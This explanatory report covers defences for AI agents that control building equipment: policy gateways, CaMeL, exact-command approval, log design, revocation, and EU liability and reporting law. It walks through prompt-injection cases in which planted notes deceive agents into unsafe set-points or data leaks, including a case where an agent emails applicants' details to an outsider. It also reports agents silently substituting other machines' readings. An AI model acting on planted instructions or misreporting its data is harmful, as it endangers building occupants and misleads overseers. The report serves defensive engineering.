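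The manufacturer should therefore assume that its agent will sometimes follow a malicious note. Ordinary code can still stop some of the consequences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but when the application's own code checked each reply before sending it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

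### A policy gateway

A policy gateway is a checkpoint outside the model that allows or refuses each command by fixed rules. In the chiller example it would make three checks:

1. It reads the name of the operation and refuses anything that is not on the agent's list.
2. It confirms that the building and the chiller are ones the agent may control.
3. It compares the requested value with the permitted range.

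The 15 °C command fails the third check, whatever the agent believes about Building 12.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, built a fuller version for a real air-handling plant with its own chiller at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Their code checks the target and the range, then checks whether a person has recently changed a setting on the plant. It then limits the size of each step and the total change per hour, and enforces a waiting time between changes. If a command passes, the code writes the value, reads it back to confirm it and records the result. It also records refused commands.

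Agents working through this layer brought the plant to its target in 12 of 14 live runs, so the limits still allowed them to be useful. The runs did not test the layer against attacks.

The attack results come from Progent, a gateway for software agents. When Ma and colleagues attacked agents behind it with rewritten injections, between 0.5% and 7.7% succeeded, depending on the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar rate, 2.6%, but notes that its attack may have been weak. Progent can also have a language model update its rules during a task, and an attacker could deceive that model. A chiller gateway with rules set by engineers would not have that weakness.

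A second AI model could check each command instead, but it could give different verdicts on the same command. *SOCpilot* (2026), which checks AI-written plans for responding to security incidents, uses a rule engine for this reason. The engine gives the same verdict on the same plan every time, even after a supplier updates its AI model, and records which rule a plan broke.

Companies can already buy or download gateways of this kind. *guardscope* (2026) lists Envoy AI Gateway and several Microsoft products, including a toolkit that applies fixed rules to every tool call.

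The platform operator should run the gateway, at a point that every command has to pass. If the chiller manufacturer ran it next to its own agent, a thief with the manufacturer's credentials could bypass it and send commands straight to the platform, as the Drift attacker did with Salesforce.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the model that reads outside text away from the decision about which tools to use. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

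1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent can call, in what order and under what conditions.
2. The program runs and collects the data, such as alarms and work orders. The planning model doesn't see any of it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and returns the values that the program asks for.
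4. The software running the program keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks any rules about which sources may supply which values.

An instruction in a contractor's note to update the firmware would have no effect on the chiller agent unless the program already contained a firmware update. But a poisoned tool description would still reach the planning model, because CaMeL treats those descriptions as trusted.

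Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on simulated office systems in which a coordinating agent gives work to specialised ones. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

All the remaining successful attacks exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, one agent fetched a summary of job applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted but pasted it into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent took the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded. The chiller manufacturer would need the same separation if its agent passed work-order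 text to the platform's ventilation agent.

The researchers also tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, one of which was to identify which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing the data. For example, a chiller agent that found an unexpected alarm could not add another test unless its program had provided for one.

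When agents couldn't find readings for the requested machine or dates, they also sometimes returned readings for similar ones, and some programs used these without detecting the substitution. An honest agent could therefore adjust Building 12 based on another building's temperatures.

### Checking authority when the command takes effect

An approval can expire, or the owner can withdraw it, after the agent has checked it but before the platform carries out the command. Suppose the facilities manager approves 9 °C for Saturday morning because a conference has moved elsewhere. On Friday night the conference moves back and the manager withdraws the approval, but the agent has already queued the change. The chiller hasn't changed, so checking the equipment wouldn't reveal the problem.

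*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes repeating the authorization check in the same indivisible step as the change. The platform would need current proof that the approval is still in force, that it covers this exact command, and that the facts it depended on still hold. Each proof would come from the system responsible for what it proves, and the agent couldn't alter it.

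All the proofs must also belong to the same approval. Suppose the manager approved 9 °C in May, before the building had a server room. After the room opened, the manager gave a new approval that accounted for it, then withdrew that approval. A check that allowed proofs from different approvals might combine the May approval, which is still in force, with the up-to-date facts from the withdrawn one. It would then accept the change even though no approval in force covers the building as it is now.

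Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories about such failures in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as someone rewriting an approved script.

The experiments compared several kinds of check on three small services, using 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized changes. Without protection, the services made all 12 unauthorized changes. Checking the item again shortly before the change still let nine through. A full check during the change stopped all 12 and allowed every authorized change. The experiments tested whether the services enforced their rules, not whether an attacker could deceive a model.

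Telling the agent that an approval is no longer valid helps, but is not a sufficient safeguard. In 36 trials where someone withdrew an approval or changed a fact it depended on, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 unauthorized changes when it received no notice and none when it did. But a withdrawal can arrive after the agent's last check, and then only the service can detect it.

The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. When one company holds the approval and another runs the equipment, as in the chiller example, the approval system issues a short-lived, single-use pass for the exact change. If the manager withdraws the approval after that, the pass can still work until it expires, so it should expire within seconds rather than hours.

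### Approving the exact command

Human approval gives little protection if the person sees only the agent's description of the planned action. A deceived agent can describe a harmful command as routine maintenance. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* showed this with three coding agents that asked for permission before merging new code. The agents had accepted a planted record of a safe change, so the reasoning they showed the user made the malicious code look safe.

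Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes putting a separate program between the agent and the system it controls:

1. The program intercepts the real command and works out its effect.
2. It shows that effect to the person on a screen that the agent can't alter, and labels anything it can't interpret as uninspectable.
3. It ties the approval to a digital fingerprint of the command.
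4. It refuses to run a command with a different fingerprint under that approval.

Weng built the analysis and the fingerprint check. The prototype assumes a secure screen and a guarantee that the agent cannot bypass the program, but it provides neither.

The prototype flagged 90.0% of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary computer tools. The other 10.0%, which all used tools on its trusted list, passed without a warning. It also asked for approval on 95.9% of 28,798 examples of normal use, and labelled 87.0% of the commands uninspectable. A longer trusted list would reduce the interruptions but let more misuse through. The analysis took only 0.056 milliseconds per command, so the main burden is the time people spend answering approval requests.

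Weng's method should suit a chiller better than a general-purpose computer, because a set-point command contains only a building, a chiller and a temperature, while the effect of a computer command can be buried in layers of code. A screen could show the chiller's change in full, for example "Building 12, chiller 1: from 7 °C to 15 °C". Firmware is the exception, because the screen can show the version and who signed it but not everything the new software will do.

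An approval should also lapse when circumstances change. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves paying an invoice, and the company then blocks the supplier. The approval no longer authorizes the payment, even though the invoice is the same. The IETF draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), which is not a standard, would have the approver sign the exact action with their own key, so that outsiders could later verify who approved what.

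### How the results compare

| Safeguard | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate work that went through | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ma and colleagues: 389 attack cases on each of five models | 1.8–52.4% | 63–90% of tasks | None |
| Filter (PIGuard) | Same | 0.8–28.0% | 33–47% of tasks | A classifier reads everything the tools return |
| Gateway (Progent) | Same | 0.5–7.7% | 58–79% of tasks | Rules for each task |
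| CaMeL | Same | 0.0–1.8% | 26–53% of tasks | Two models, and a full description of what each tool returns |
| Check as the change takes effect | Santos-Grueiro: 24 prepared cases | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 changes | Under 1 millisecond on average |
| Approval of the exact command | Weng: 1,330 misuses and 28,798 normal commands | 10.0% passed without a warning | 4.1% of commands passed without a prompt | 0.056 milliseconds, plus a person's time |

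Only the first four rows come from the same test, so the last two can't be used to judge which safeguard is strongest. Within those four rows, CaMeL gave the best protection on most models but greatly reduced the share of tasks the agent completed. On GPT-5.4-mini, Progent was about as secure as CaMeL (1.5% of attacks succeeded, against 1.8%), and the agent completed 74% of its tasks with Progent, compared with 53% with CaMeL. The models tested were mostly small or older, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL generally reduced task completion less for the strongest models.

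A gateway is the best place to start for the chiller, because the chiller's six operations are easy to list and the gateway's rules don't depend on how well a model can plan. CaMeL makes more sense for an agent with many tools and less predictable work.

### The command that every rule allows

The 9 °C command is harder to stop, because it is within the range and the agent has permission to send it.

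| Safeguard | 15 °C | 9 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gateway | Refused, because it is above the range | Allowed |
| CaMeL | Impossible if the program contains only permitted temperatures | Allowed, if the program sets 9 °C for an empty building |
| Check as the change takes effect | Refused, because no approval covers it | Allowed under the standing permission |
| Approval of the exact command | A person sees the figure and can refuse | Nobody is asked, because the permission is standing |

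CaMeL fails here. Suppose the planning model writes a program that sets 9 °C if the building is empty and 7 °C if it isn't. The false note causes the second model to return "empty", so the program sets 9 °C. The attacker has decided which of two legitimate steps the program takes, without adding a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and it doesn't break CaMeL's guarantee.

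The false-data attacks described earlier are the closest test of this problem. They succeeded 22.2% of the time against Progent and 25.0% against CaMeL without extra rules. Adding rules to CaMeL lowered the rate only to 23.1%. The researchers blamed the small improvement on a software bug that lost track of where some values had come from.

A stricter version of CaMeL, which also tracks indirect influence such as a note that determines which step comes next, stopped all of these attacks. But the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. The chiller agent would have a similar problem. If no work order could influence a set-point, the agent could not act on a false note that the building was empty, but it could not act on a true one either.

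The 9 °C command is wrong because Building 12 is full, so a safeguard needs occupancy data from a source other than the note. The platform could require a current reading from the door-access system before it accepts anything above 8 °C during working hours. Santos-Grueiro's design allows for this, since it lets an approval depend on facts from other systems. The attacker would then have to falsify the door-access reading as well as deceive the agent.

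Limits on the pattern of changes would reduce the harm even if the lie went undetected. If the gateway allowed a rise of only 1 °C an hour, the water would take an extra hour to reach 9 °C, giving people in the building more time to complain. Once the manager had set the temperature back to 7 °C, Joo and Kim's check for recent human changes would stop the agent from immediately raising it again.

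Rules that depend on earlier actions can be general. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a language for writing them. One example requires software tests to run after the latest edit and before anyone saves the change. A chiller rule could similarly require an occupancy reading taken after the latest work order. If all these safeguards failed, the temperature trigger described in the previous section would still restore cooling when the server room became too warm.

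A person might catch the 9 °C command if the owner required approval for it. The facilities manager in Building 12 would know that the building was full, but someone at the manufacturer watching 200 buildings would not, and would probably approve a modest change with a plausible reason. The approval screen should therefore show the requested temperature next to the number of people in the building, using a count from the door-access system instead of the agent.

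### Tired approvers and lost work

A person asked to approve all 800 of the chiller agent's daily set-point changes would soon approve them carelessly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that frequent requests also push people towards broad "remember my approval" settings, while infrequent requests leave old permissions in force.

The practical solution is for the agent to ask for approval only when an action would cross a set boundary. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, work freely inside an isolated area and ask only when an action would leave it. Similarly, the chiller's agent can change the set point within a standing range without asking. This is a good compromise for comfort cooling, but it also means that nobody sees the 9 °C command, because it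 falls within that range.

Another option is an AI approver. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives a separate model the raw command and a report of its effects, and keeps the result only if the model approves. This suits software, where a system can try a command and discard the outcome. A warm morning in Building 12 can't be undone, although a simulation could estimate the command's effects for the approver. The approver can also make mistakes, so it is better used to add refusals than to override the gateway's refusals.

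The loss of useful work is a serious objection to strict safeguards. When Ma and colleagues also tested Progent on more open-ended tasks, such as shopping and everyday errands, the share that a GPT-4o-mini agent completed fell from 46.7% to 6.7%, and 12.7% of the attacks still succeeded. The results in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) might lead a manufacturer to prefer a filter. A filter called PromptArmor cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5% while the agent completed 90% of its tasks. CaMeL cut the attack success rate to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks.

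However, those figures don't show how well PromptArmor would work against an attacker who kept rewriting the note. A filter is a reasonable extra layer, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard between a contractor's note and the chiller.

Strict limits also hinder the chiller agent less than an agent that runs errands, because its tasks are few and repetitive, and engineers can write its rules in advance instead of having a model guess them for each request. If the gateway refuses a useful action, the agent can still open a work order explaining what it tried to do. A delay of a few hours matters little when the aim is to save energy, but it matters more when a chiller has stopped. The owner could approve a specific restart procedure beforehand for that case.

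### Rules for every product

A gateway needs rules for each kind of equipment, and detailed rules take work to write and maintain. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, published in July 2026, found no practical way to generate such rules automatically with high accuracy. The operator of a platform that hosts equipment from 50 manufacturers can't expect its own staff to know the safe limits of every machine.

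*NOMOS* (October 2026) offers a partial answer. It turns written policies into fixed checks on tool calls, verifies the checks before use and needs no language model while the agent works. It can also test a new rule on records of past activity. A chiller manufacturer could try a proposed limit on last month's set-point changes and see which ones it would have blocked, before the limit stops a change that a hospital needs.

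Automatically translating the manual into rules would also carry over any false limit in it. The building owner should therefore set each building's range separately from the manufacturer's limits for the machine.

The work is manageable for a product like the chiller because all 200 buildings can share the rules for six operations and differ only in their temperature ranges. Standard descriptions of equipment, such as those the OPC Foundation maintains, could let a platform use the same form of rule for every maker's chillers. A manufacturer that can't state in six lines per building what its agent may safely do probably shouldn't give the agent control yet.

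### The gateway as a new target

A gateway concentrates trust in one place, so anyone who can rewrite its rules can permit 15 °C in every building, and the platform will treat the commands as approved. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the guarantees fail if an attacker compromises the checking program, its rules or the systems that supply its facts.

A gateway is still much easier to defend than the agent. If it reads only operation names, targets and numbers, and no free text, an attacker can't manipulate it with a planted note. It can also be short enough for an engineer to review closely, which nobody can do with a language model. The core of Santos-Grueiro's checker is 227 lines long, and Weng's prototype is about 500.

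The platform operator can also limit the damage by not storing customers' credentials in the gateway, so that breaking into it wouldn't expose them. A change to the rules could require signatures from both the platform operator and the building owner, like the two signatures suggested earlier for firmware. The chiller's controller should also block the gateway from changing its built-in temperature limits.

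Gateways can also fail without an attack, and the platform must then either accept unchecked commands or refuse all commands. For the chiller, refusing is safer as long as the controller falls back to its ordinary schedule, as described in the previous section. Staff also need a way to adjust the chiller by hand during the outage, using a login that the agent doesn't share.

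## Who must detect a failure, stop it and answer for it?

The building owner is usually the first to notice a failure, the platform operator can stop the commands fastest, and the law places most of the duties on the manufacturer. In the invented chiller example, each of the three needs records that the other two hold to do its part well.

### Three records of one wrong temperature

The false work-order note led the agent to set Building 12 to 9 °C on a hot morning. The manufacturer's log shows the agent reading that the building was empty and saving some energy. The platform's log shows a valid token and a temperature within the permitted range. The owner gets complaints about the heat, which suggest an ordinary mechanical fault.

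Comparing the three records would reveal some failures, but not this one.

| Agent requested | Platform received | Chiller is set to | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 8 °C | 8 °C | Normal operation, or a deceived agent |
| Nothing | 9 °C | 9 °C | Someone is using a stolen credential |
| 8 °C | 9 °C | 9 °C | The connector is faulty, or an intruder has altered it |
| 8 °C | 8 °C | 9 °C | Someone changed the chiller from inside the building, or its controller is faulty |

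The manufacturer holds the figures in the first column, the platform operator holds those in the second, and the owner holds those in the third. When an agent has been deceived, all three sets of figures match, so detecting the problem requires an outside fact, such as the number of people in the building.

Software that flags unusual commands can help, but it raises false alarms. The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real problems. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the agent's 800 daily set-point changes, it would raise 8 false alarms a day, or 2,920 a year. If attackers sent ten harmful commands a year and the detector caught them all, about one alarm in 290 would be real. A command that the platform received but the agent never sent is a much stronger warning than an unusual one,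 so staff should look for those first.

### What a log entry needs

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. To avoid the same problem with the chiller, each log entry should link the change to an agent, a person and a task.

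| Field | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 48213, in all three companies' logs | Which records belong together |
| Times | Sent 02:00:04, applied 02:00:09 | Whether the command waited in a queue |
| Agent | Energy-tuning agent, with its model and connector versions | Which software asked, and whether an update came first |
| Person | Facilities manager, standing approval of 4 May | Who allowed it |
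| Task | Overnight energy saving | What the agent was doing |
| Sources | Work order 771, weather forecast | What the agent relied on |
| Credential | The token's serial number, never the token | Which credential to revoke |
| Change | Building 12, chiller 1, from 7 °C to 8 °C | What to restore |
| Result | Allowed by the gateway, read back as 8 °C | Whether the change took effect |

CISA and its partners want the AI's identity in the log to be distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. A token that names only the facilities manager would not meet this requirement.

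Companies are more likely to leave out the list of sources than any other field. If work order 771 turns out to be false, staff can use the list to find every other change that relied on that order. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute because it may omit the source that mattered.

Each of the three companies should keep its own copy of the records, because an intruder at the manufacturer can rewrite the manufacturer's log but not the other two.

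Ten years of set-point changes, at one kilobyte per entry, would take up about 3 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Ten years is a sensible period because manufacturers can normally be liable for a product for that long under the EU rules described below.

### Shutting off the agent

Suppose staff discover on Thursday that the agent has been acting on false information since Monday. Before disconnecting it, they should confirm that each chiller can run safely on its own controller. They can then work through five steps.

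| Step | Who can act | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend the agent | The manufacturer; the platform operator can also block its requests | Commands already in a queue, and anyone using stolen tokens |
| 2. Revoke tokens and stored approvals | The platform operator; each owner can withdraw its own approval | Tokens that the platform doesn't recheck |
| 3. Disable the connector | The manufacturer; the platform operator can refuse its connections | Scripts and schedules stored in the building |
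| 4. Check changed settings | The owner, using the platform's log and readings from the chiller | Changes that nobody logged |
| 5. Restore known values | The owner's staff, with the manufacturer's help for firmware | Damage from the heat |

The platform operator should be able to take the first three steps without waiting for the manufacturer, whose systems may be under attack. Each owner should be able to do the same for its own five buildings.

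Suspending the agent would not stop someone who sends commands directly with stolen credentials, as the Drift attacker did. Revoking only the current tokens isn't enough, because the agent's software could exchange a stored approval for new tokens. API keys and OPC UA certificates have to be revoked separately. Scripts that the agent left on devices may keep running after all three steps, because they don't need the agent.

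The agent can change three settings in each building (the set-point, the schedule and the firmware), so staff have 600 values to check. To check the firmware, they can compare the installed copy's digital fingerprint with the one the manufacturer published. They should read the installed copy's fingerprint with a separate tool if they can, because a compromised controller could report a false one.

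CISA and its partners advise operators to maintain a "known good state" they can restore from a backup. In this case, the backups from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday nights might contain bad values. Sunday's would be clean, but restoring it in full would erase any changes staff had made since. With a good log, the operator could reverse only the agent's changes. The operator would also have to recall about 50 work orders, the number the agent opens in four days, in case a technician was about to act on one.

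The order of the steps matters. If staff restored the set-points before revoking the credentials, the agent or an intruder could change them again.

Recovery is much easier if the owner has prepared for it. The agencies' May 2026 guide to AI agents recommends putting resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). For the chiller, that means saving the old value before every change.

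### Why a revoked token can still work

A platform can check an agent's token by verifying the signature and expiry time itself, or by asking the authorization server whether the token is still valid. The first method is faster, but it can't detect a revocation. If the platform uses it, revoking the agent's access prevents the agent from getting new tokens, but the tokens it already has keep working until they expire.

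*longest delay after revocation = token life + time a command can wait in a queue*

In this example, the platform operator revokes access at 03:20, just after the server has issued a token. An intruder holds that token and sends one command per second.

| Token life | Token stops working at | Commands sent after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 03:30 | 600 |
| 1 hour | 04:20 | 3,600 |
| 24 hours | 03:20 the next day | 86,400 |

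If commands can also wait in a queue for 30 minutes, the last command sent with the one-hour token could take effect at 04:50.

The platform can avoid most of this delay by checking with the authorization server before every change. At 800 changes a day, that averages one request every 108 seconds, a very small load. The platform could still check tokens itself when the agent only reads telemetry. If the authorization server doesn't respond, the platform should refuse the change, as it would if the gateway failed. Blocking the agent at the policy gateway would also take effect immediately, whatever the token's expiry time.

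### Reporting the incident

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the security of their digital products. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within a month for a severe incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability.

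The manufacturer reports once, through a single EU platform. The report goes to the cybersecurity response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, except in unusual cases, to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer's complaint can start the reporting deadline. A complaint that Building 12 is too warm would probably not make the manufacturer aware of an attack, but one that includes a log entry for a command the agent never sent probably would. The reporting duty also covers products that the manufacturer no longer supports.

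It is less clear whether the manufacturer would have to report the false note. TechTarget describes actively exploited vulnerabilities as security flaws that attackers have used, and gives malicious code and compromised sensitive data as examples of severe incidents. The note contains no code and exposes no data. The agent's tendency to act on the note could be called a flaw, but every current agent has that weakness to some degree.

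It is also unclear whether the act covers a break-in confined to the agent's cloud server. The act covers a digital product and the manufacturer's cloud functions that the product needs to work. The chiller's controller is clearly a digital product, but the chiller can cool a building without the agent, so the agent's server might not be covered. The platform operator has the same reporting duty for its own products, but the building owner has none under this act.

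The rest of the act applies from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). An unofficial copy of the act on cyberresilienceact.eu includes a duty to protect commands and settings against changes the user has not authorised. That would cover a command sent with a stolen credential. The 9 °C command is harder to classify, because the owner had authorised changes within that range.

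### Who pays for the damage

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. An injured person must show that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026.

The directive protects people rather than companies. It covers death, injury and damage to property, except property used only for work. If the chiller failed, a hospital patient who suffered heatstroke could claim, but a company whose servers overheated or a shop that lost a day's sales could not. The losses that a chiller agent is most likely to cause therefore fall outside the directive, and compensation for them depends on contracts and other national law.

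If a product is defective because of a security weakness, the manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a criminal exploited that weakness. A contract can't limit what the injured person may claim. Where several companies are liable, the person can seek the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

| What went wrong | Who may be liable to the patient | What is unclear |
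|---|---|---|
| A false note deceived the agent | The chiller manufacturer | Whether an agent that acts on a plausible lie is defective |
| The language model ignored a clear instruction | The manufacturer, and perhaps the model supplier | Whether the model was defective or the manufacturer chose the wrong model for the task |
| The platform accepted a value above the range | The platform operator | Whether the software failed or the owner entered the wrong range |
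| An intruder used a stolen credential | Any company whose weak security made its product defective | Which company's weakness led to the harm |
| The owner brought its own agent | That agent's maker | Whether the chiller manufacturer approved the connection or merely made it possible |

The last row matters because a manufacturer can be liable for another company's component if it authorised the connection. According to the European Parliament and Council, offering the technical means to connect or recommending a brand does not count as authorisation.

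The patient would still have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs, and must presume a defect if the company does not. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. One example in the directive is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

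An agent on sale before 9 December normally stays under the old rules, which date from 1985. But a substantially modified agent counts as a new product, even if the change was made by a software update. If a manufacturer launched an agent in 2025 to read alarms, then updated it in 2027 so that it could change firmware, the new rules would probably apply, because the update would add a purpose and a hazard that the manufacturer had not foreseen in its original risk assessment.

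The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five had made no publicly known progress. A patient in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on the old national rules until the new law is in force.

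The EU also planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system. By October, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

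### Machinery rules from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The Next Web notes that the new regulation covers AI-based safety functions for the first time and that manufacturers of some high-risk products will no longer be able to certify them themselves. The Next Web also argues that a file of limits under Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard performs a safety function. If so, whoever writes the file might have made a regulated safety component.

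A separate reform, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), points to a narrower reading, although it changes a definition in the EU's AI Act. Under that definition, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely to automate work or improve performance do not qualify. The definition would cover an agent that decides when to stop an overheating compressor, but not one that chooses between 7 °C and 8 °C to save energy. This gives the manufacturer a reason to describe its agent as an energy saver, even if owners come to rely on it for safety.

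The same reform removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems, as Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent AI safeguards to the machinery rules. Ståhl and Romani, both trade union officials, call the wait a two-year limbo for workers. The change is meant to spare manufacturers from proving the same machine safe under two laws. That is reasonable, but the machinery rules will apply for up to 19 months before the AI safeguards are due.

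Standards may fill part of the gap. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft European standard on protecting machines against corruption, which covers tracing logs and collecting evidence. Engineers can use standards to work out how to build such a log, but standards don't create a legal duty to have one.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The rules in the United Kingdom depend on where the building is. Northern Ireland had the same 9 December deadline for the product liability rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, and the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the Machinery Regulation also applies there. In the rest of the country, product liability falls under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which also makes producers liable without proof of carelessness and excludes damage to business property, but defines a product as goods or electricity.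 A patient in Manchester who wanted to claim against the maker of a cloud agent would therefore first have to argue that the agent counts as goods, whereas a patient in Belfast could claim under rules that name software.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have differed on whether software is a product. In most states, a business also cannot recover purely financial losses through a product liability claim, so the owner of an overheated office would again depend on its contract. The closest federal reporting law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which directs CISA to require reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. The duty to report falls on operators of critical infrastructure rather than on the maker of the product, as it does under the European act.

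### What to demand from the vendor

Because these laws leave most business losses to contracts, an owner should settle the main points before connecting the agent. CISA and its partners advise operators of industrial equipment to demand several things from vendors:

- **Disclosure.** The contract should require the vendor to describe every AI feature in the product.
- **A list of components.** The vendor should list the software in the product, explain how it uses AI and say where the models run.
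- **Notice of unsafe behaviour.** The vendor should tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate actions.
- **Limits on data.** The contract should state where the vendor stores operating data and whether it may train AI on it.
- **An off switch.** The operator should control when AI features are on or off.

The agencies also suggest asking whether the product can work on site, without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

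A component list would show the chiller owner which language model the agent uses, but not how easily outsiders can deceive that model. The owner should therefore also ask the manufacturer for notice before it changes models, and for test results on the new one. The duty to disclose unsafe behaviour is useful because ordinary security notices cover flaws in code, and an agent that acts on false notes may have no such flaw.

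The AI's off switch has to leave the chiller working. If it also disabled remote alarms, owners would hesitate to use it in an emergency. They should test the switch once a year in an occupied building, on a mild day.

These demands come from voluntary advice, and one customer among 40 may not have the bargaining power to insist on them. Vendors can also use contracts to pass the risk to customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A chiller owner should look for a similar clause before giving a vendor's agent control of a server room.

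### When a platform restricts outside agents

The platform operator has more influence than any single owner because it can set conditions for every agent that connects. Its terms could require each agent to use its own identity, pass through the gateway, keep the log fields listed above and have a named contact who answers the phone at night. They could also let the operator suspend an agent immediately. Salesforce had that power when it removed Drift and Gainsight from its marketplace.

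The security case for such terms is strong. The operator sees requests for all 200 buildings, so it may notice an attack before any owner does. It must also deal with the consequences if a badly built agent floods the platform with commands.

But the operator may also sell its own agent. Siemens, for example, sells engineering agents and has planned a marketplace for other companies' agents. Such an operator could cite security to exclude a rival, or require rivals to pass tests that its own agent doesn't have to. Owners would lose the chiller manufacturer's expertise and might have to buy a weaker agent from the platform operator. The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products a right to share the data with a company of their choice, but sharing telemetry with the chiller manufacturer doesn't give its agent permission to change a set-point.

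A complete ban could also make the platform less safe, because an owner determined to use the agent could give it an employee's password. The platform would then log the agent's changes as the employee's, and the operator could not suspend the agent without locking out the employee.

The product liability directive may discourage the best arrangement, in which the operator tests and approves the chiller agent. Approving the agent authorises the connection, so the operator might share liability if the agent proves defective. It would have a better argument that it authorised nothing if it left its interface open to everyone. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by making clear that a security check alone does not make the operator responsible for the agent.

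Restrictions are easier to justify when the operator publishes them, applies them to its own agent and gives reasons for each refusal. A rule that every agent must have its own identity would be easy to justify, but a rule that only the operator's agent may change set-points would need evidence that other agents can't meet the same safety conditions. Emergency suspensions should take effect at once and be reviewed within days.
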